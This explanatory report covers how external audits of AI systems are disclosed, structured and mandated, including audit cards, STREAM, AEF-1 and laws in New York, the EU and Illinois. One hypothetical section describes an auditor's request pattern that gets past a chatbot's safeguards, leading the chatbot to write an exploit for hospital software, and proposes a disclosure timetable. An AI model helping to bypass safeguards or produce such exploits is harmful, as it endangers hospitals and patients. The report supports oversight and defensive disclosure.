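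Brundage and colleagues combine several of these for audits of frontier AI companies. The board, relevant executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions. Before the auditor finished the report, the company could correct factual errors and respond to the preliminary conclusions. Its objections would stay on the record where appropriate, so readers could see how the auditor dealt with them.

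The auditor's statement is an important safeguard, since a company writing its own summary could describe a serious failure as an "area for improvement". But even a fair summary can be too vague to use. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool needs to know which patients the tool fails on, not just that the auditor had reservations. The FDA faces a similar problem with new medical devices. It releases a summary of the safety and effectiveness evidence and limited data after removing confidential information.

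Access on request can satisfy researchers who need more detail, but its conditions can restrict what they say about the audit. Under HireVue's non-disclosure agreement, for example, a reader who found a mistake in the company's audit couldn't freely tell anyone. A better agreement would forbid readers to reveal specific secrets, such as source code, but leave them free to criticise the audit.

Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board tell American accounting firms about defects in their work. The board doesn't publish the defects that a firm fixes within 12 months, which gives firms a strong reason to fix them. Twelve months would be much too long for a frontier model, because the company might replace the model several times before customers learned about a fault.

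Raji and colleagues recommend issuing all audit results in a report and registering every report, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved readers. A register would make it harder for a company to commission several audits and publish only the best one. Suppose that a hiring tool has a serious fault, and that any one audit has a 20% chance of missing it. If a company commissions five independent audits, the chance that at least one of them misses the fault is

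1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67,

or 67%. A company that published only that audit could truthfully say that an outside auditor had found no serious fault. To prevent this, the register should list each audit when it begins. If it listed only finished reports, a company could cancel an audit that was going badly and leave no trace.

These forms of disclosure work best together. A register shows that an audit took place, a public summary gives customers the main results, and a regulator or board with the full report can check that the summary leaves out nothing important. Then only passages that would cause specific harm need to be redacted. Where no regulator has the power or skill to use the full report, the public version needs to contain more.

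### A finding that could help a criminal

Suppose an auditor testing a chatbot already on the market finds a pattern of requests that gets past its safeguards. The chatbot then finds a previously unknown security flaw in software many hospitals use and writes a program to exploit it. The chatbot's developer can strengthen the safeguards, but only the maker of the hospital software can fix the flaw.

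*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a way to handle findings like this one. "Dual-use" here means abilities that can pose a serious risk to public safety but may also help people defend against it. Whoever discovers one would report it to a coordinator, preferably in government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to "defenders", organisations that can reduce the harm, before the public learned of them.

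In one of the proposal's scenarios, a developer finds partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which verifies the finding. In another, academic researchers discover that a biological design tool could help someone create dangerous pathogens. Government laboratories check the result, and companies that make DNA to order work on better screening of customers' orders. Kolt and colleagues also propose sharing evidence of dangerous abilities with other developers and with independent experts who can keep it secure.

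For the hospital case, a sensible timetable might be:

| When | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | The chatbot's developer | The exact requests and the chatbot's replies |
| Same day | The government's cybersecurity agency | How serious the finding is, and enough evidence to check it |
| Same day | The maker of the hospital software | The hole and the program that exploits it, but not how to get past the chatbot's safeguards |
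| Within days | Other AI developers | The type of request, with enough detail to test their own models |
| When a patch is ready, or at once if attacks begin | Hospitals | What to install, disconnect or watch for |
| After the repairs, or at a fixed deadline | The public | The developer and model, the kind of crime, the dates, and whether anyone has retested the safeguards |

The public account should leave out the requests and the attack program, even after the deadline. The deadline is meant to stop the developer from hiding the failure, and the auditor can report the failure without explaining how to repeat it. Leaving them out also makes it harder for the developer to claim that a merely embarrassing finding is dangerous. If the developer and the auditor disagree about a detail, the agency or another expert who has seen the evidence can decide.

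The developer controls the safeguards and may not need the standard 90 days to fix them, but hospitals may need longer if they have to test a patch before installing it. The auditor could therefore set an earlier deadline for reporting that the safeguards failed and a later one for describing the flaw in the hospital software.

If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer can't withdraw the copies or be sure that users keep its safeguards. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* says early warning helps only while attackers don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. If the model is downloadable, the auditor should warn the software maker and hospitals as quickly as possible, because secrecy lasts only until someone else makes the same discovery. Defenders have limited time even if the model is closed. In the biological scenario, many more groups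 could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months.

The proposal has not become a working system. It built on reporting requirements in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and it called for Congress to assign the coordinator. More recent federal initiatives have proposed a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University, but that might not handle a finding about biological weapons. Before testing for dangerous abilities, an auditor should therefore find out which agency would accept such a report and how to send it securely.

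## What an audit report should contain

Readers of an audit report need to know the results, which version of the system the auditor tested, how long the company allowed for the work, and who paid for it. Several groups have drawn up lists of what a report should include, and researchers have used two of these lists to check what published reports leave out.

### Audit cards

The most general list is the audit card, a structured summary of the circumstances of an audit. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) identifies 24 items worth reporting, based on a review of 25 papers, and sorts them into three principles and six features. It also draws on eight of the ten expert interviews conducted. An auditor can publish the card on its own or add the same information to an existing document, such as a system card.

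The three principles apply to every part of the report:

- Justifications are the reasons for choosing a test, a measure and a way of reading the scores. Readers need them to judge whether the test fits the claim.
- Assumptions are what has to be true for the test to say anything about real use.
- Limitations are the constraints on the work, and the conclusions that the evidence can't support.

An audit report should justify the auditor's choices and state the audit's assumptions and limitations. For example, the auditor of a hiring tool might explain that they counted interviews rather than job offers because the tool only affects who gets an interview. The report might also state the assumption that next year's applicants will resemble last year's, and the limitation that only 40 people from one group applied.

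The six features are more specific. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 published reports on each feature, and the last column of the table gives the average scores out of 2.

| Feature | What to report | Why readers need it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise, training and background, which can be anonymous | To judge whether they had the right skills, and whose point of view is missing | 0.75 |
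| What | Version, parts tested, exclusions, harms considered, plans to repeat the audit, changes that would make it obsolete | To avoid applying the result to something the auditor didn't test | 1.25 |
| How | The set-up, why it measures the ability or risk in question, and what the scores mean | To judge whether the test measures what the auditor claims | 1.15 |
| Access | Level of access, documents, computing power, time, staff and money | To see which faults the auditor could have missed | 0.35 |
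| Integrity | How the company chose the auditors, their pay, contract terms and other ties | To look for pressure on the result | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, how to send corrections, a plain summary, definitions, and who receives which results | To know whether anyone looked for mistakes, and to read the terms as the auditor meant them | 1.10 |

### What 20 reports left out

The 20 reports date from 2023 to 2025 and concern frontier models. Staufer and colleagues scored each report on nine items, giving 2 points for a full account, 1 for a minimal account and 0 for none. The average score per item was 0.86. Among the three principles, reports scored highest on limitations (1.30), followed by justifications (1.10) and assumptions (about 0.6).

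Only seven reports gave any information about access or resources, and only three gave any about integrity. Those three mostly described contracts with the people who supplied human scores for comparison, not with the testers. No report stated what would make its conclusions stop applying. Practice varied even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44.

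Thirteen of the reports came from developers and seven from outside bodies (METR, Apollo Research and government institutes). The published scores average 0.97 for the outside bodies and 0.80 for the developers, but all seven outside reports scored 0 for integrity. That omission matters less for a government institute, which doesn't depend on the developer for income, than for a private evaluator that needs the developer's permission to test its next model.

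The auditors had little guidance on what to disclose. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, international declarations and company policies. Eight called for disclosure of matters such as conflicts of interest, and only two called for disclosure of access and resources: the European Union's AI Act, read with a draft of its code of practice, and the International AI Safety Report.

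The scoring is crude, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge, and it gives points for disclosure rather than good practice. A report could get 2 points for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. The categories are also broad. Review scored a respectable 1.10 although only six reports described any form of review, probably because the category also covers summaries and definitions. In scoring the frameworks, Staufer and colleagues gave the European rules credit for integrity, although they note in their appendix that the draft code required checks for conflicts of interest but did not require developers to report them.

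They also wrote the list themselves, then used it to score reports whose writers had never seen it. The low scores for access and integrity are still convincing, because a reader can easily check whether a report mentions the time allowed or the source of funding. Small differences between the overall averages are much less convincing.

### STREAM and a newer count

A second list, STREAM (the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), is much more detailed but covers only benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists 28 criteria in six categories: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's scores, comparison scores from humans or another baseline, and the interpretation of the results. The first version doesn't cover red-teaming or experiments that measure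 how much a model helps people with a task.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the developers' own spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. None met the remaining seven. All three reports lacked sample questions, a full account of the elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would disprove their conclusions.

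That count takes the best example of each criterion from any of the reports, so it overstates how well each report did on its own. The Gemini report fully or partly met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to any one test. The Claude Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another.

Some of the missing details change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to choose one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer, and on that version o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but readers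 of the o3 report had no warning that the easier format might hide a difference.

The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The comparison is rough because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. The original report showed that the model was improving but not that it had reached expert level.

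Reed and colleagues scored the reports carefully. Two people usually scored each test separately, all three researchers discussed disagreements, and the companies could object before publication. But McCaslin had also led the work on STREAM, and three reports are a very small sample. The researchers chose them partly because they were more detailed than most, so typical reports at the time were probably worse.

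The two counts used different criteria, so comparing them can't show whether reporting improved. Both cover reports from before mid-2025, and developers have released many models since.

### How the proposals compare

Four other proposals cover some of the same ground. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier audit report to follow a standard structure that includes the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. In 2024, Lam and colleagues proposed a criterion audit, which centres on public criteria and the auditor's decision on each one.

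*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses "assurance" to mean a constructive examination of both what a system does and how an organisation builds and runs it. The examiner starts with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, from deciding whether a system is worth building to monitoring it in use, and then interviews everyone from managers and developers to users and the people affected. Finally, the examiner rates the work against a table of best practices and fills in a report template modelled on business accounting, with recommendations for improvement.

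Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. The trials revealed problems specific to each system, but the researchers ran the trials themselves, and the experts could only judge how useful the framework looked. Nobody has yet shown that people outside the research team would write better reports with the template.

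AEF-1 is a standard and checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that the non-profit lab Transluce founded and chairs. The forum published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for the work as well as for the report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these conditions as enough access, computing power and time, and freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results.

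SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard. It discloses which configurations it could test and for how long, who funded the work, and whether anything it withheld affects the conclusions. A developer can point out confidential business information in a draft but has no authority to remove unfavourable findings.

The table compares the six proposals. The AEF-1 column is based on the accounts by SecureBio and by Adan and colleagues. A dash means a field isn't prominent in the proposal, though a detailed template may still include it.

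| Field | Audit card | Frontier audit (Brundage) | Criterion audit (Lam) | Carnegie Mellon | STREAM | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Version, parts, exclusions, harms | Systems, company practices, risks | The audited system | Every stage from purpose to monitoring | Threat, exact version | Configurations tested |
| Criterion | What different scores mean | Company's claims, rules, best practice | Public criteria set beforehand | Table of best practices | Scores that would rule a danger in or out | – |
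| Method | Set-up and reasons for it | Reasoning behind conclusions | Evidence for each criterion | Interviews, data, models, test results | Questions, grading, elicitation, number of runs | Tests, harness, tools, settings |
| Access and resources | Access, documents, time, staff, money | Assurance level | – | – | Safeguards active in the test | Access, dates, effect of any shortfall |
| Auditor and conflicts | Skills, selection, pay, contract | Financial ties | Independent auditor | Examiner from outside the team | – | Funding and other conflicts |
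| Limits | Assumptions and limitations | Assurance level | – | – | Uncertainty; what would disprove the conclusion | Whether redactions matter |
| Conclusion | Plain summary | Conclusions and recommendations | Decision on each criterion | Ratings and recommendations | Overall level of ability or risk | Results and interpretation |
| When it lapses | Changes that make it obsolete | Validity conditions | – | – | – | – |

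All six include what the auditor examined, how they examined it, and what they concluded. They differ more on the circumstances of the audit. Audit cards, the frontier audit and AEF-1 all include financial details because they are meant for outside auditors, whose independence readers may doubt. STREAM is for reports that developers write about their own models, where readers already know who did the work and who paid. It has the most detail on the test itself, a subject that audit cards leave largely to other guides.

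The proposals are therefore more useful together than as alternatives. An outside auditor testing a model's biological abilities could use STREAM to describe the test and an audit card for almost everything else.

### "No serious risk", one field at a time

Suppose a company announces that "an independent auditor found no serious risk" in its chatbot. A reader can conclude from this only that someone outside the company reportedly reached a favourable view of something. Each of the invented entries below changes what the announcement means.

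1. **Scope.** "We tested version 3.1 for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon." The conclusion now covers one version and one danger. It says nothing about cyberattacks, or about bad medical advice.

2. **Criterion.** "We would have called the risk serious if the model had matched the typical virologist's score of 40% on our laboratory problems." A reader can now disagree with the standard. A model that does slightly worse than a virologist could still be a great help to a beginner.

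3. **Result.** "The model solved 35 of 100 problems." That is below the threshold, but the 95% uncertainty interval runs from about 26% to 44%. The test therefore can't exclude the possibility that the model is as good as the experts on problems of this kind.

4. **Access.** "We had four days with the version that customers use. It refused to answer 30 of the problems." This changes the picture most. The model got 35 of the 70 problems it attempted right, or 50%. It would have needed only five correct answers from the other 30 to reach the experts' 40%. The low score may reflect the safeguards more than any lack of ability, so the danger depends on how easily someone could get past them.

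5. **Integrity.** "The company chose us and turned down our request for a version without safeguards. We hope to test its next model." The refusal may have had a good security reason. But the missing test is the one that would have settled the question raised by the 30 refusals, and the auditor had a reason not to press the point.

6. **Review.** "A virologist with no ties to either organisation read our draft and thought that 'no serious risk' was too strong." Readers now know that at least one qualified person disagrees, and why. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to AI companies, likewise asks them to let evaluators disclose such disagreements.

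7. **Lapse.** "Our conclusion no longer holds if the company changes the model or its safeguards." If version 3.2 comes out a week later, the report is a record of an older product.

A careful reader of all seven entries would conclude something like "In a short test, version 3.1 with its safeguards on scored a little below virologists, and it might well match them without the safeguards." The auditor's original sentence wasn't a lie, but it would have misled a hospital or government that relied on it. The auditor would already have known all seven when writing the report, so adding them would have required no further testing.

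### Should everyone use the same form?

A shared form would make reports easier to compare. Comparison is hard when, for example, one developer gives human scores and another doesn't. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, argues that clear and consistent reporting helps regulators, companies and consumers compare systems and assess risks. A form also makes omissions easier to notice, because a reader is more likely to spot an empty box marked "funding" than to realize that an ordinary report never mentioned who paid for the audit.

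This is plausible, but the surveys show only that reports omit important facts. They don't test whether a form would lead auditors to include those facts or readers to draw better conclusions. An experiment could give the form to half of a group of auditors, then ask readers of both sets of reports what each audit had and hadn't established.

An auditor could also complete every part of a report and reveal very little. Brundage and colleagues list the risk that auditing becomes "a checkbox exercise" among the field's most urgent problems. On conflicts of interest, for example, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the employment check in AEF-1 misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his hypothetical case, an evaluator has given his shares in an AI company to his sister, and the company offers him a well-paid job while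 he is evaluating it. He also argues that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's fear of losing access to future models.

Adding a box for each of these would help, but auditors could still leave out anything the boxes didn't cover. It would be better to add a general question as well, such as "What else about your relationship with the company might a sceptical reader want to know?" An auditor who left out a job offer would then have given a misleading answer, and couldn't defend the omission by saying that no question covered it.

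The time needed to complete the audit card checklist is a more serious objection for small auditors. It has about 70 questions, which would take nearly 12 hours to answer at ten minutes each. That is little in an audit lasting months, but it is more than a day's work for a student working alone to test a commercial product. Staufer and colleagues accept that the checklist could burden small organisations and urgent audits. They put the most important questions first and don't expect every auditor to answer the whole list. Auditors can also answer some questions once for all their audits, as SecureBio has done by publishing its standing rules on funding, redaction and conflicts.

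A reporting form can also exclude people if it is used to decide who counts as an auditor. Adan and colleagues studied 12 projects that evaluated AI in African settings and found that all of them relied on time-limited resources. They warn that well-resourced organisations have written most of the minimum standards, including AEF-1, and may have built in assumptions that don't hold elsewhere. Auditors should therefore report how much access and time they had, but the form shouldn't require a minimum of either. A fault found in two days of testing is still a real fault, though readers can give less weight to a favourable result from such a short audit.

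Readers outside the contract also can't easily check many of the statements on a form, such as whether the company pressured the auditor or whether three people really spent four weeks on the work. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and sometimes legal action. A specific statement like "the company requested no changes" is at least easier to disprove than a vague one like "we maintained the highest standards of independence", because a former employee might have emails that show the company did request changes.

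An auditor can help readers by separating what its team observed from what the company told it. For example, "We counted 30 refusals" and "the company told us that version 3.1 is its strongest model" deserve different amounts of trust. When details are too sensitive to publish, another outsider can inspect them and confirm that they exist. Reed and colleagues gave developers credit under STREAM for this kind of confirmation.

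Different readers also need different things. The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed thought other evaluators got more use from the reports than policymakers, who have little time and tend to read them at a high level. An engineer repairing a model needs the settings of each test, while a hospital administrator needs to know whether to buy it. Tests vary too. STREAM's questions about human comparison scores make sense for a virology exam but not for an inspection of a company's security. UK AISI still lists how flexible report templates should be as an open question, because outside evaluators may have to carry out many kinds of evaluation.

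These objections count against a single long form more than against a short one that every audit shares. The best arrangement is probably one common page, followed by a technical section that suits the kind of test. The common page would contain:

- the exact version and parts tested, and what the auditor left out
- the criterion, who set it and when
- the main result, with the raw counts if there are any
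- the access, time and staff available, and anything the auditor asked for but didn't get
- who chose and paid the auditor, and any other ties to the company
- the most important faults that the audit could have missed
- the changes that would make the conclusion lapse
- who checked the report, and whether anyone disagreed with it

One auditor could fill this in within an hour or two, and a busy official could read it in a few minutes. Auditors should be able to answer "we don't know" or "the company wouldn't tell us", but not delete a question.

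## Audit reports required by law or public pledge

A standard form for audit reports has little effect unless someone is required to use it. By December 2026, New York City, the European Union and Illinois had included outside examination of algorithms in laws or official codes, and six AI companies had promised it to the White House. The rules differ in who needs an audit, what standards the auditor applies, who sees the report, and what happens after a bad result.

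| Rule | Who needs an audit | Judged against | Who sees the report | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring or promotion tools | No pass mark; the auditor calculates impact ratios | The public, in summary | No duty to change anything under this law |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | The act's duties and any codes of conduct the company has joined | Regulators in full; the public without confidential passages | The company follows the recommendations or publishes its reasons for not doing so |
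| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Largely the company's own risk thresholds | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary at most | The company has to reduce the risk before going ahead |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | The act, including a safety framework that the developer writes | The act has rules on reporting and publishing results | The state can seek a penalty if the company broke the law |
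| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Each company's internal controls | A committee of the company's board | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem |

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, and the selection rate and impact ratio for each group. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although rejected candidates may still sue under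 ordinary discrimination law.

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. If an employer bases 45% of its decision on an interview, 40% on the tool's score and 15% on references, the law doesn't cover the tool, but it would if the first two weights were swapped. Outsiders can't see the weights, and an employer that considers its tool exempt doesn't have to tell anyone why.

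For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Wright and colleagues point out that these counts don't give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. If all of them did, the rate was about 5%, but if only 40 did, including all 18 that published reports, it was 45%. They use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the absence of a report shows neither that an employer broke the law nor that it obeyed.

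Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. That might mean that most tools treat groups roughly equally, but employers also have a reason to publish good results and to decide, after seeing a bad one, that the law doesn't apply to them. As a hypothetical example, say 70 of 100 audited tools have ratios above 0.8. If employers publish 20 of those 70 audits and only one of the other 30, then 20 of the 21 public reports (95%) will show ratios above 0.8.

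Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. They found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but the account of how the definition was narrowed fits what the students found.

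The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In a December 2025 audit of that enforcement, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about such tools to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. (They were potential violations partly because of the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers.)

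Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law. A rejected applicant seldom knows that software was involved, and the notice that would reveal it is one of the things a non-compliant employer leaves out. The penalties themselves aren't trivial. They start at up to $500 and rise to as much as $1,500 for each later violation, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year of daily use could cost

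$500 + 364 × $1,500 = $546,500.

But a large fine deters few employers if the city almost never looks for violations.

An amendment requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short statement would remove much of the ambiguity. The statement would name any software that scores or ranks applicants and say whether the employer thinks the law covers it and why. The city could then check a random sample. Employers would have to disclose more, but exempt employers wouldn't have to pay for an audit, and failing to file would be a violation.

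### The EU's audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act gives companies much less room to decide that they are exempt. The European Commission designates the platforms and search engines that reach 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company has to give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer questions. The company chooses the auditor, but the auditor can't have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

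A 2023 Commission regulation supplies templates for the auditor's report and the company's reply. The auditor must assess each duty with reasonable assurance, the more demanding of the two usual levels, and reach a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. The report must also describe the methods, list any outside experts consulted, declare the auditor's interests and, if the auditor couldn't assess a duty, explain why.

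Suppose an auditor finds that users can't properly search a platform's archive of advertisements. The auditor gives a negative conclusion on the platform's duty to provide a searchable archive, and recommends a fix and a timetable. The platform then has one month to write an implementation report, in which it either adopts the recommendation or explains why it won't and what it will do instead. It must publish the audit and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential passages from the public version, but must give the regulators the full text and its reasons for the removals.

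This arrangement is better than a bare list of results because a reader can see the finding beside the company's answer and, a year later, check whether the company did what it promised. The overall opinion is less useful because a single negative conclusion makes it negative. A platform that fails one duty out of 80 gets the same opinion as one that fails 40.

The first reports came out in November 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This leaves readers without an independent view on the most disputed questions, though it is understandable that a firm wouldn't want to contradict a regulator.

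The template also can't make a vague duty precise. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has an advertising archive, but has to use judgement to decide whether it has "diligently" assessed the risks its service poses to elections or to children's health, and two auditors may set different standards. The conclusions of two reports may therefore not be comparable even when the reports share a format.

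The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover, but it has to establish the violation itself, even after an adverse audit. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, followed its own investigation. The audits may still give the Commission leads, or evidence that a company knew about a fault and didn't fix it.

### What the EU asks of outside model evaluators

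The EU's separate AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones on those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. As Tech Policy Press notes, it sets out when an independent assessment is required.

Under the code's safety chapter, a developer must have qualified outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own testing. The developer can skip outside testing only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

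The exceptions seem reasonable, since repeating every test for a minor update would waste scarce expertise. But the developer makes the first judgement in both cases, much as an employer does under New York's law. Unlike the employer, the developer must justify its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It sends the office a report on each model, attaches any available reports from outside evaluators, and must explain why if there were none. The public sees a summary only as far as is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so a customer probably can't tell when an audit is missing, though the AI Office can.

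The term "qualified" also needs a fuller definition. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators and has published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The think tank interface wants the office and EU member states to increase the supply of assessors through competitions and grants, and to consider expanding government testing bodies. Without more assessors, the exception for a failed search could become routine.

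Signing the code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The underlying duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

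The AI Act requires less outside scrutiny of many ordinary products. High-risk systems, including hiring software, need a "conformity assessment" before they go on the market. But most of these are self-assessments, and only a few cases require an outside body, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*. The vendor of a hiring tool would therefore assess its own product under the AI Act, while an employer using the same tool in New York might need an outside auditor. The institute recommends mandatory independent audits that include affected people.

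### American states move from disclosure to audits

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have required yearly outside audits of companies developing the largest models. The governor vetoed it. The law that California adopted a year later, SB 53, instead makes developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the reasoning: the companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions, collects evidence about how well these work, and gives public bodies the means to check. The report concludes that California still needs a stronger system for evaluation and assessment. (One of its contributors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

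In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. California and New York already required large developers to disclose their safety practices, but Illinois was the first state to require them to hire an independent party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley sees this as a shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

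The Illinois act requires audits of frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The rules on disclosures to the state and on whistleblowers take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must have a safety framework and an audit starting a year later.

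The developer must publish and follow its framework for catastrophic risks, including those from using its own models internally. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. A compliance audit can establish whether the developer kept to its framework, which outsiders usually can't tell, but not whether the framework was good enough. A developer can also make the audit easier to pass by promising less. The state could therefore have the auditor list important risks that the framework leaves out, even where leaving them out breaks no rule.

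The maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company with an audit duty, and a much smaller share for the largest. The penalty is higher than Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an audit at their lowest assurance level, but about the same as the starting price at the second level. A company that compared only the penalty and the price of an audit might therefore pay for a modest audit and resist a deeper one. Damage to its reputation or penalties for several violations would change that calculation.

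Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois together amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. That seems right for disclosure, but only one of the three states requires audits, and no developer has yet had to produce a report under its law.

Other states are working on who may act as an auditor. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from a group that campaigns for such laws, describes three measures from 2026:

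- Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend a licensing system for independent auditors, which legislators could consider in early 2027.
- California's SB 813 has a state agency bring together working groups to set standards and procedures for them.
- California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit.

A register would help a company or regulator find an auditor and check their record. The ban on unregistered auditors should apply only to people who sell audits or carry out audits that a law requires. If "audit" included any outside test of an AI system, researchers would have had to register before testing commercial products for *Gender Shades*, and a newspaper would have to register before running a test of its own.

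### Federal drafts and the White House accord

Congress has considered both compulsory and voluntary approaches. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, with the government acting as auditor. The VET AI Act would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to write voluntary guidelines for outside assessors, intended to make private audits more consistent.

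President Trump chose a pledge. On 29 September 2026 he signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. It has four layers, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
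2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

Large companies often divide their financial controls in a similar way. The advantage is that the external auditor reports to directors who can overrule the managers responsible for the fault. But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord also doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's report, so a company could announce that it had passed even if the report to its directors was less favorable.

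The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
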